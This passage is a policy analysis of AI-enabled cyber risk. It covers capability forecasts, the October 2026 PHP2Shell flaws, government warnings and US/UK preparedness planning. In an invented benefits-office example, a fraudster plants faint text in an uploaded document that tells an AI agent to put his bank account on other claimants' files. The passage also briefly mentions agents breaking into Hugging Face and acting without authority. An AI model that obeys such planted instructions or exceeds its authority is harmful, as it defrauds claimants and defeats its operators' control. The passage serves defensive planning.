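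AISI's staff are better placed than most experts because they test many models before the public can use them. Their error is therefore more informative than one by a panel of outsiders, though it concerns one institute in one year. It also suggests caution about the Delphi study, whose experts gave their final answers before Mythos Preview or either Astra model existed and may have assumed slower progress than occurred. But simply raising their estimates wouldn't reliably correct them, because the tendency to exaggerate extreme outcomes would have made them too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

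### From capability to attacks

A 34-fold increase in the time horizon doesn't imply 34 times as many attacks, because a model that can carry out an attack won't necessarily be used for one. AISI notes that an attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. The attacker also needs a reason to choose the victim and a way to profit.

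A longer horizon doesn't raise the success rate evenly either. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of network would take a human expert four hours. A model with a two-hour horizon would often fail, and one with a nine-hour horizon would usually succeed. If the horizon grew to 90 hours, little would change for that network, because the model could usually break in already. Harder targets would become vulnerable later. A planner would therefore see successful attacks rise in jumps as different kinds of victim came within reach, even if the horizon grew smoothly.

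Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per attempt, the 3,000 attempts in the invented example would cost about $500,000 and cause $90 million of damage. Criminals receive only part of what their victims lose, but even 1% would cover the computing. The number of attacks is then more likely to be limited by access to a suitable model and by two things that tests of models don't measure, the risk of arrest and the work of turning stolen data into money.

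Access is the easiest of these to forecast. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring, so the release of a capable one matters more to many criminals than the release of the best commercial model. AISI found that earlier open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months, but that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed by only 4 to 7. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Haigh puts the gap at 4 to 6 months but says only that such models will likely arrive during 2027. His wider window is sensible because the measured gap is based on a few models and developers could decide not to publish their weights.

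It is harder to say what criminals would then do. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects most of them to buy packaged AI tools rather than become expert hackers. He expects attackers to target companies' AI agents within 6 to 18 months, and criminal services to offer ready-made agents for multi-step attacks within 18 to 36 months. He gives no probabilities, so his forecast can't be entered into a risk model. But unlike the other methods, it recognizes that the number of capable attackers could rise suddenly when one group starts selling a good tool, even if the best AI model stays the same.

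A company planning its defences could take the number of groups and attempts from records of ordinary attacks, adjust the success rate when AISI publishes new tests, and ask experts to estimate the remaining quantities. For attacks on its office assistant, there are too few records to do this, so the company would have to test the assistant itself and use a wide range for the number of attackers. Either calculation would soon need updating. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, so a success rate that was reasonable in one annual budget could be badly wrong in the next.

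## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 and the case for acting early

Months before Haigh advised organisations to distrust old risk analyses, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) gave a similar warning. On 22 June 2026, six senior officials from their cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page appeal to the leaders of companies and public bodies. They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months.

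### What the agencies predicted and requested

The agencies thought frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, without saying what would happen in those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced restricted models would reach the public within the year. That reading is reasonable because open models closely follow the leading ones, but the agencies did not make that forecast.

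The agencies asked leaders to assess their risks, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and keep up with new guidance. In practice this meant disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported software, limiting who can access critical systems, and rehearsing how to respond to a breach. The agencies acknowledged that none of these actions was new.

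The warning's signatories gave no data, probabilities or examples of attacks, and CyberScoop noted that they didn't cite classified sources either. The signatories may have known more than they published, but a company director couldn't verify that.

They also treated AI almost entirely as a tool for attackers and defenders. They didn't mention prompt injection, poisoned data, stolen models or agents that act without authority, though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three weeks later. They urged organisations to build AI into their security operations but didn't warn that attackers could manipulate those systems. They announced no funding or deadlines of their own.

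### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Four months later, governments on several continents took websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The security company Calif had found the flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently a few weeks later, also with AI. PHP isn't AI software, so the episode is a test of the agencies' warning about AI as a tool but provides little evidence about attacks on AI systems.

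Both flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, involve what PHP leaves in memory when a request fails. In one, a request runs out of memory while PHP is still setting up its internal data, and PHP cleans up the half-finished data as though it were valid. In the other, PHP keeps using information about an old request after releasing the memory that held it. An attacker who controls what is in that memory may be able to run commands on the server without a password. The PHP team (2026) rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 in *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* and warned that only an update would fully remove them.

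PHP's developers had seen signs of the first flaw two years earlier. In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the first comprehensive audit of PHP's core in over a decade, according to PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025). @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the memory problem while fixing problems the audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it, some possible fixes would have broken existing programs, and the security team couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, later called this a structural failure. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). A government had paid early to find flaws, but the project lacked the people and procedures to deal with the problems that were found.

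Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and the fix came out 71 days later. The developers kept the flaws secret until almost the end. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the last hours in Universal Time:

1. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, with false claims about their severity but no technical details.
2. At 19:30 the PHP project announced a fix for the next day, a day earlier than planned.
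3. At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
4. At 07:41 on 21 October the security company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it more than six hours early. Attackers could now study the changes before most users could install them.
5. At 14:00 the PHP project released the fix to everyone.

Britain's NCSC told organisations to consider going offline if they couldn't fix their systems immediately, as LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reported. American and EU officials gave similar advice. A British minister said that 32 government services were offline and four partly unavailable, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. The Dutch digital identity service and the Paris police website went offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that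 carried its guidance.

### Confirmed break-ins

On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, despite millions of attempts. Germany's cyber security agency had found the flaws harder to exploit than expected (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The situation changed within days.

On 24 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw attackers run commands on three decoy servers, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell : des pirates ont réussi à exploiter les failles critiques de PHP*. He had configured the decoys to make attacks easier, so the attacks proved that the method worked but not how often it would work on other servers. Two days later CISA, the American cyber security agency, added both flaws to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to act.

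The best-documented victims used firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* describes how the security company Dream reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' logs. From 19,000 firewalls, the attackers identified 240 vulnerable ones in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and broke into 24. They also took over a management server at an organisation affiliated with the US government and stole login credentials. Dream suspects a Chinese operation but hasn't attributed it to a specific group.

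Palo Alto Networks has confirmed attacks on its firewalls, and its research unit verified the attackers' tools and results, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so this is stronger evidence than Dream's report alone. The same unit withdrew an earlier claim about a European government because it couldn't link that break-in to PHP. Dream found AI programming tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

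By mid-November, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attackers have therefore exploited the flaws, but nobody has documented the mass attack that many people feared.

### Whether the shutdowns prevented a disaster

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) said that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Millions of website owners took no visible precaution, so they can serve as a rough comparison group.

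About a week after the fix, 11.2 million PHP services had a safe version and 32.5 million still reported a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). As far as anyone knows, attackers did not take over a large number of the 32.5 million, so the difficulty of the attack probably protected more websites than the updates did. An attacker has to know how a server's memory is arranged, which varies with the version of PHP and the software around it. Dream found that only about 10% of attempts succeeded even against a single model of firewall, where the attackers could work out the arrangement beforehand.

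The comparison is imperfect. Some suppliers install a fix without changing the version number, so part of the 32.5 million was safe. Filters run by companies such as Cloudflare blocked attacks on some of the others. The owners who went offline may have had the most valuable data, and some break-ins may remain unknown.

Officials also had to decide before they knew any of this. On the night of 20 October, they knew of two severe flaws, a video of a working attack and no public fix. According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the security company Trail of Bits later said it had built an exploit that worked reliably against ordinary configurations, but it kept the code private. If criminals had written something similar that night, a few hours offline would have seemed a minor disruption by comparison. The case for staying offline was much weaker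 once an organisation had installed the fix.

The episode is consistent with the June warning, but dangerous flaws appeared in widely used software long before AI could find them, including Heartbleed in 2014. The growing number of flaws found is better evidence that AI has changed something. Researchers were on course to find about twice as many in 2026 as in 2025, which was already a record year. On 19 November PHP's developers released another update, which fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities in the newest version, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

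### Why governments might act before an attack

The argument for early government action has five premises. Two are about timing, and the other three are reasons for governments to act instead of leaving the matter to companies.

Defences usually take longer to build than attacks. PHP's developers took two years to get from the first signs of a flaw to a fix. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the finished exploit to a new target in hours, though the open models it tested failed. Organisations can then take weeks to install a fix, as Georgios Smaragdakis of Delft University of Technology explained in IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026). Some defences, such as switching off a website, take only minutes, but an organisation first has to know which of its systems use PHP.

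Some losses are also permanent. A company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but it can't recall copied medical records or model weights, even if it updates its software the next day. This is a better argument for reversible precautions, such as a short shutdown, than for permanent rules, which can also do lasting damage.

Weak security harms people who had no say in it. Suppose an online shop has a 5% chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million and its customers $9 million. A $200,000 measure that prevents the breach would save the shop $50,000 on average, but would save the shop and its customers $500,000 together. A shop that considers only its own money won't buy it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes a similar problem among security companies. A company that rushes to publish a secret flaw gains publicity but leaves other companies' customers exposed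 for hours.

The premise that governments have intelligence that companies lack is plausible for the plans of foreign spies, but it doesn't fit what happened in October. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had known about the flaws since August. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark*, published on 21 October, said that Cloudflare was reporting attacks while Australia's cyber agency knew of none. Governments can still act on such information in ways companies can't, as CISA did when it set a deadline for federal agencies.

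Finally, governments run websites and AI systems themselves. A ministry, like a bank, can justify protecting its own servers without a theory of market failure. This is the least controversial premise, but it gives governments no reason to regulate anyone else.

### Organisations with weak defences

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that AI puts "trailing-edge organizations" at particular risk. These organizations rely on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. Some have neglected security fairly rationally, because they offer attackers too little profit to be worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken this reasoning by making each additional attack cheaper.

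An attack is worthwhile when its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. Suppose a successful attack on a small clinic would bring in $5,000, and 10% of attempts would succeed. Each attempt is then worth $500 on average. That is too little for a hacker whose time costs $2,000, but enough for one who could run an AI agent for $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest range. The clinic could therefore become a target even if its security stayed the same.

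Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to exploit new flaws sooner, so these organisations would have to become faster than today's best defenders. Most are far from that speed. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported, and many small websites had to wait for a hosting company to install the fix.

The known victims of PHP2Shell, however, owned corporate firewalls, and at least one had links to the US government. The attackers had to adapt their exploit to each product, so they had good reason to choose a product that many valuable targets used. The effort this required protected small websites with unusual configurations, but that protection will shrink if criminals get models that can adapt an exploit in hours.

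### Objections

Critics can reasonably distrust a warning such as the Five Eyes statement because it can hardly turn out to be wrong. Security agencies get more money when people are afraid, and each alarm followed by little harm makes the next one less credible. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that the headline figures in October "measured the wrong thing". They counted exposed servers and attempted attacks, which are poor guides to how many servers attackers compromised. The critics are right about how the agencies worded their warning, but leaders can still weigh the benefits of the advice against its drawbacks. The agencies could also easily have added a forecast that people could check. To invent an example, they could have given a 70% probability that by 22 June 2027 anyone can download a model that completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

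Others accept the danger but doubt that forecasts are useful. If updates and backups are already worth the money as protection against ordinary criminals, an organisation should have them whether AI transforms hacking in six months or thirty years, and the money spent on forecasters could go to technicians instead. The NCSC's finding that attackers mostly use old weaknesses supports this view. But organisations can't do everything at once, and a forecast can help them decide whether to replace an old system this year or over the next five. Basic security also doesn't stop prompt injection, so a company considering the approval rule needs some estimate of how likely one is.

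Early rules may lock the wrong standard into law. If a government had required prompt injection filters in 2023 and certified them against known attacks, companies might have spent years buying the kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues later broke. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a report about its hacking abilities, although according to CyberScoop, older models and open Chinese ones could already do what the report described. Governments can reduce this risk by giving rules an expiry date and requiring results instead of particular products. CISA's order worked this way, naming two flaws and a deadline, but it came three days after the attacks on the firewalls began. Broader requirements such as "adequate security" are much harder to enforce.

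Companies also know their own systems better than any ministry does, which is a good argument for letting them choose their own methods. In October, officials gave everyone the same advice, though a company whose host could install the fix within minutes had little reason to go offline for long. The argument is weaker where companies don't know what software they run. Security specialist Patrick Jordens told IO+, "You don’t buy PHP; you buy a website." Knowledge isn't always enough either, since PHP's own developers knew about the memory problem in 2024. A government could require organisations to keep a list of their software and be able to update that software within a set time, and leave the rest to them.

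*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Wyatt Hoffman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that building defences may also alarm rival states. A state that relies on machine learning for its defence has a reason to break into rivals' networks to learn their methods before they use them. The rival sees only an intruder and may assume that an attack is coming. This is a serious objection to defences that depend on spying, but it hardly applies to software updates. The PHP fix, for example, protected servers in China as well as in the United States. A rival could still worry that a well-defended country would feel freer to attack others, and no set of defensive measures fully removes that worry.

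### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss from a cyber attack. If the probability of the attack is *p*, the measure saves $200 million × *p* on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is greater than 10/200, or 5%. This assumes that the measure always works and has no other benefits, that at most one such attack happens during its lifetime, and that the buyer cares only about the average result.

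The first and third assumptions are easy to relax. If the measure costs *C*, prevents a share *e* of the loss *L*, and saves *B* even if the attack never comes, it pays when

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*e* × *L*)

If a measure prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If it prevents the whole loss but only $40 million would fall on the buyer, the buyer's threshold is 25%. At a probability of 15%, the measure would then be worthwhile for the country but not for the company paying for it. The online shop has the same problem on a smaller scale.

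The figures in this table are invented, and each measure is assumed to prevent the whole of the loss listed:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if the attack comes | Saved in any case | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take management pages off the internet | $0.2 million | $50 million | $0.3 million | Any probability |
| Close public websites for six hours | $0.5 million | $60 million | Nothing | 0.8% |
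| Install updates faster | $10 million | $200 million | $6 million | 2% |
| Replace all unsupported systems at once | $60 million | $200 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Close public websites for a week | $30 million | $60 million | Nothing | 50% |

A sceptic who puts the probability at 3% and a pessimist who puts it at 30% can both accept the first three measures and reject the week-long closure. They disagree only about replacing every old system at once, so it would be worth paying for a better forecast before making that decision. People with different forecasts can still agree on a measure if it is cheap compared with the loss from an attack or also helps against ordinary crime. Taking management pages off the internet meets both conditions, and it would have blocked the attackers' way into the firewalls in October.

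A government can sometimes avoid choosing between the sceptic and the pessimist by spending in stages. At a probability of 4%, the original $10 million measure loses $2 million on average. The government could instead spend $1 million on preparations and the other $9 million only if it sees a warning sign. If a sign precedes 80% of real attacks and appears 5% of the time when no attack is coming, the government has an 8% chance of seeing one. The average cost then falls to $1.72 million and the average saving is $6.4 million, for a net gain of about $4.7 million.

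This works only if the government can finish the second stage after the sign appears and before the attack. In October, 23 hours passed between the first leak and the release of the fix. That was enough time for an owner who already knew their website ran on PHP to switch it off, but far too little to replace an old system or hire a security team.

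## How the United States and Britain prepare

In October, only organisations that knew who could order a website taken offline benefited from the 23 hours between the leak and the PHP fix. Preparedness planning means settling such questions before an attack. For AI systems, it can follow nine steps: list the systems in use and what they depend on, choose scenarios, set warning signs and the decision each triggers, rehearse, share information about incidents, set minimum standards, repair quickly, keep a fallback, and revise the plan on fixed dates. The American and British governments have taken up most of these steps, but few of their measures have a public record of results.

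### One agent in a benefits office

Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit uses an AI agent to handle its post. Each day the agent reads 5,000 letters and documents from claimants, looks up their files and drafts replies. It can also change a claimant's address or bank account. A fraudster uploads a tenancy agreement with faint text that tells the agent to put his bank account on other people's files. This is an ordinary indirect prompt injection attack, though the agency and its figures are invented.

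The agency's list of AI systems should name the model and its supplier, the outside software, every source of text the agent reads, the tools it can use and the people who can switch it off. Writing the list might expose the problem, because one team may have connected the agent to the post and another to the payment system without anyone deciding to let strangers' documents influence where benefits go. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to identify and tag all their publicly exposed systems (CISA, 2026). That is a good start, but an agent on a server that no outsider can reach is still exposed through the documents it reads.

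The agency can't plan for every attack, so it should choose a few scenarios that call for different responses. One is the hidden instruction. Another is a compromised software package, as in the LiteLLM case, which would require the agency to replace passwords across its network. A third might be the supplier suddenly withdrawing the model.

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND study, offer a decision framework for national governments. They assume that nobody knows exactly what AI-run attacks will be able to do or when, but that hostile actors will use them. Their guiding questions cover possible actions in private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. The framework concerns AI as the attacker, but the same approach works for the benefits office. Who calls the model's supplier?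 Who asks the banks to freeze the fraudster's accounts, and when do the police take over? Questions like these reveal decisions that nobody has been responsible for. The agency still has to say what would prompt each decision:

| Warning sign | Decision | Who decides, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| The same bank account appears on three unrelated files | Stop payments to it and reread the letters | Duty officer, the same day |
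| More than 260 changes of bank account in a day, when 200 is normal | Remove the agent's right to change bank accounts | Duty officer, within 15 minutes |
| Another user of the same model reports a new injection method | Test the agent against it | Head of security, within a day |
| The agent uses a tool it doesn't need for the letter it is reading | Switch the agent off and start the fallback | Duty officer, at once |

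If claimants change their accounts independently of one another, the daily number of changes will usually be within about 28 of the average of 200. More than 260 changes in a day would then almost never occur by chance. In practice the number might jump when a bank closes, so the second sign triggers a mild response that the agency can easily reverse.

A patient fraudster could stay below the first two thresholds by changing ten files a day and using a different account for each. To catch him, staff could phone 20 randomly chosen claimants a day whose accounts had changed. If 10 of each day's 210 changes were fraudulent, staff would have about a 64% chance of reaching at least one victim on the first day and 87% within two days. The calls would work even if the agency had misjudged how the attacker would get in.

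### Rehearsing the response

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials and companies talk through their response to an invented incident. At the benefits office, someone might announce that it is seven o'clock on a Friday evening and that 340 bank accounts have changed since morning. The duty officer may discover that she can lock employees' accounts but not the agent, which runs on the supplier's machines, and that the supplier's helpline is closed until Monday. An exercise lets officials find such problems in an afternoon, before a real incident.

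On 13 June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts worked through an attack on a system that contained AI and practised sharing information about the attack, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). A second exercise in September simulated an AI incident in the financial sector. CISA used both exercises to write its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. CISA works with companies through the JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

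In *Thoughts*, a participant in a CISA exercise who writes as josephtlucas called the exercise valuable and wanted more of them, but disagreed with how it framed the problem. He thought "information sharing" was too broad a goal, because a cloud provider, a seller of security products and the Justice Department hold different data and have different reasons to keep it private. He suspected that channels for sharing already existed and that companies considered sharing too risky. He also doubted that AI incidents needed their own procedures. For the benefits office, he is partly right, because freezing a fraudster's account takes the same work no matter who changed the file. However, few existing procedures cover when a duty officer should switch off an agent.

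Other exercises have revealed similar gaps. In the simulated crisis described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues), governments depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. The researchers suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage. The benefits agency, for example, could require in its contract that the supplier hand over the agent's logs within four hours and answer the phone at weekends. The researchers also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. Participants in RAND's exercises on a rogue AI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), asked for a detailed response plan before any crisis.

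According to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, the council of US federal agencies' security chiefs was preparing its second government-wide tabletop exercise in October 2026. On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reported. CISA advised organisations to practise their response plans regularly and name the people allowed to contain an attack. It said it had responded to numerous such incidents but did not say how many.

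### Who tells whom

After the attack, the benefits office would want to warn other agencies that use the same model. The most useful details to share would be the hidden text, the model version and the sign that exposed the fraud. But publishing the text would give other fraudsters a template, so the office needs to share it within a restricted group it trusts.

CISA's playbook describes how companies and other organisations can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and how the agency uses it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the centre jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's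 *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

Several industries already have centres of this kind. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using them. IT-ISAC is one of these centres, so it has an interest in the matter, but the benefits office example illustrates its point. An agency that has to report the same stolen payments to a fraud centre, a government centre and an AI centre may report late to all three. A separate AI centre would be more useful for weaknesses shared by a hospital, a bank and a ministry that use the same model, since each would otherwise report to a different centre.

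Legal risk may deter companies from sharing information more than the choice of centre does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for defence and exchange information about threats. Congress has kept the law going with short extensions, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has called for a long one (FDD, 2026). As of November 2026, the law was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The government has also set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, where operators of critical infrastructure can discuss threats with officials. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections, which had let executives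 discuss incidents without fear of regulators or antitrust cases.

The most advanced American channel handles software flaws, not incidents. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI companies, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for vulnerabilities. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that a White House official said it would stop them from wasting effort on the same flaws. Engineers from industry and government check the reports and decide which flaws to fix first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* stresses that participation is voluntary and that companies should consider liability and confidentiality before they join. At the launch, the White House declined to name the participants.

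Gold Eagle could help the benefits office if someone found a flaw in the software that connects its agent to the payment system. It would be less useful against the hidden instruction, because no single supplier can develop and distribute a fix for the agent's tendency to follow such text.

### Minimum standards

In January 2025 the British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Developers and operators who follow the code keep track of their models and data, secure the supply chain, document prompts, test systems before release, and monitor how they behave in use, among other steps. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

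The standard is most useful to the benefits office when the office is buying the agent. The office can require suppliers to meet it without writing its own requirements, and can reject a supplier that can't explain where its training data came from. But meeting the standard wouldn't prove that the agent resists injected instructions. A supplier can test its agent thoroughly against last year's attacks, but Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests are weak evidence of how an agent will handle an attacker who adapts. The office would need a separate rule that a person must approve any change of bank account prompted by an outside document.

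The American and British agencies support such restrictions. In guidance issued with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, they urged organisations not to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. This guidance is also voluntary.

The European Union has chosen legal duties instead. Its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits count as high-risk. An agent that only updated addresses might not, so two agents with the same weakness could fall under different rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must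 also protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so today the Act would give a benefits agency in the EU little more legal protection than one in Britain. Meeting the ETSI standard doesn't establish that a system complies with the Act's high-risk rules, because the European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support them.

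### Three days and eight days

CISA's directive of 10 June 2026 gives federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws. A 2021 directive had usually allowed two weeks for a flaw that attackers were known to be using. The new directive sorts flaws by whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. In the worst cases, an agency must also check whether someone broke in before it installed the fix.

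Accounts of the three-day rule differ. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said it applied to flaws with three or more of the dangerous attributes, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says it applies when all four are present. Under Wiley's reading, but not Butera's, an agency could take longer than three days to fix a flaw that outsiders can reach, exploit automatically and use to gain total control, as long as no attacker is known to have used it.

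The rule is less burdensome than it sounds. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Butera said CISA had rejected a 24-hour limit because it wanted a deadline agencies could meet, but agencies must do so after severe cuts to their staff and budgets.

Wiley's lawyers called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worried that people would mistake them for a schedule that every company should follow. They also pointed out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no fix, or flaws that attackers already use but CISA hasn't yet listed. The gap on flaws with no fix matters most for AI, because no update will make the benefits office's agent immune to hidden instructions. The quickest repair is to remove the agent's permission to change bank accounts. An agency that measures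 its security only by how fast it installs updates could install every one on time and still leave that permission in place.

Agencies had until 7 August to change their policies and must apply the new deadlines from 7 December. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is extending similar rules to its providers on the same date, nearly six months earlier than planned. Providers that don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, according to FedRAMP (2026). The 2021 directive, by contrast, didn't penalise agencies for missing deadlines, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes.

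On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Government teams had also used frontier AI in a series of internal events to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, and had then fixed them.

To see how much the faster repairs might help, suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting an open flaw. Over 50 days, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over eight days it is about 8%, and over three days about 3%. Cutting the repair time from 50 days to eight therefore reduces the risk much more than a further cut to three would. But the risk isn't the same every day. Attackers can now build an exploit within hours of a fix being released, and if most attacks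 come in the first two days, repairing flaws in eight days or even three won't prevent them.

The British and American figures measure different things. Three days is a legal limit for the worst 1% of flaws, while eight days is a reported repair time for weaknesses that the British service identified. British departments may fix their most dangerous flaws much sooner than eight days, and American agencies may take months over minor ones. Narayan's figure also comes from the government that runs the service. Repair times by severity and the number of weaknesses still open would be more informative, since a department can lower its average by fixing the easy ones first.

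### Working without the agent

After the duty officer switches the agent off, 5,000 letters still arrive each day. If the agency has 100 trained employees who can each handle 30 a day, 2,000 go unanswered every day, and the backlog reaches 20,000 in ten working days. If half the letters can wait, the same employees can handle the 2,500 urgent ones with time to spare. The agency therefore needs to decide in advance which letters are urgent, and its employees need to remember how to process them.

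In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, listed 16 policy options in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). One is a fallback, meaning a predefined alternative, such as a rule-based program or a manual procedure, that keeps a critical security function going when an AI system fails, becomes unavailable or behaves in unintended ways. GAO wrote about AI that defends computer networks, but the idea applies equally to an agent that handles benefits.

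GAO grouped its options under four goals. The options for improving guidance and practice include harmonised security requirements and better sharing of threat information. The research options include more places to test AI and better ways to manage agents' identities, which would help an agency tell which agent changed a file and on whose authority. The largest group, with seven options, concerns control over AI security tools. Besides the fallback, it includes human approval for consequential actions that an AI initiates, testing tools before and during use, and keeping unpredictable AI out of important functions until someone has certified it. The last group covers the workforce, including ways to keep employees' existing skills, without which the benefits office could not use its fallback.

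GAO found that AI had made familiar attacks faster and larger, and that it helped defenders search code and network traffic. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends, so a buyer can't easily compare two security tools that each claim to stop AI attacks. Several experts GAO consulted complained of fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing.

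The 16 options are choices rather than recommendations, so no agency has to adopt any of them or explain why it didn't. Some also conflict in practice. If a person must approve every important action, a defensive AI may respond too slowly to an attack that takes minutes. The benefits office could resolve this by letting the agent's monitoring software remove permissions without approval, since a mistaken removal does little harm, but requiring a person to restore them.

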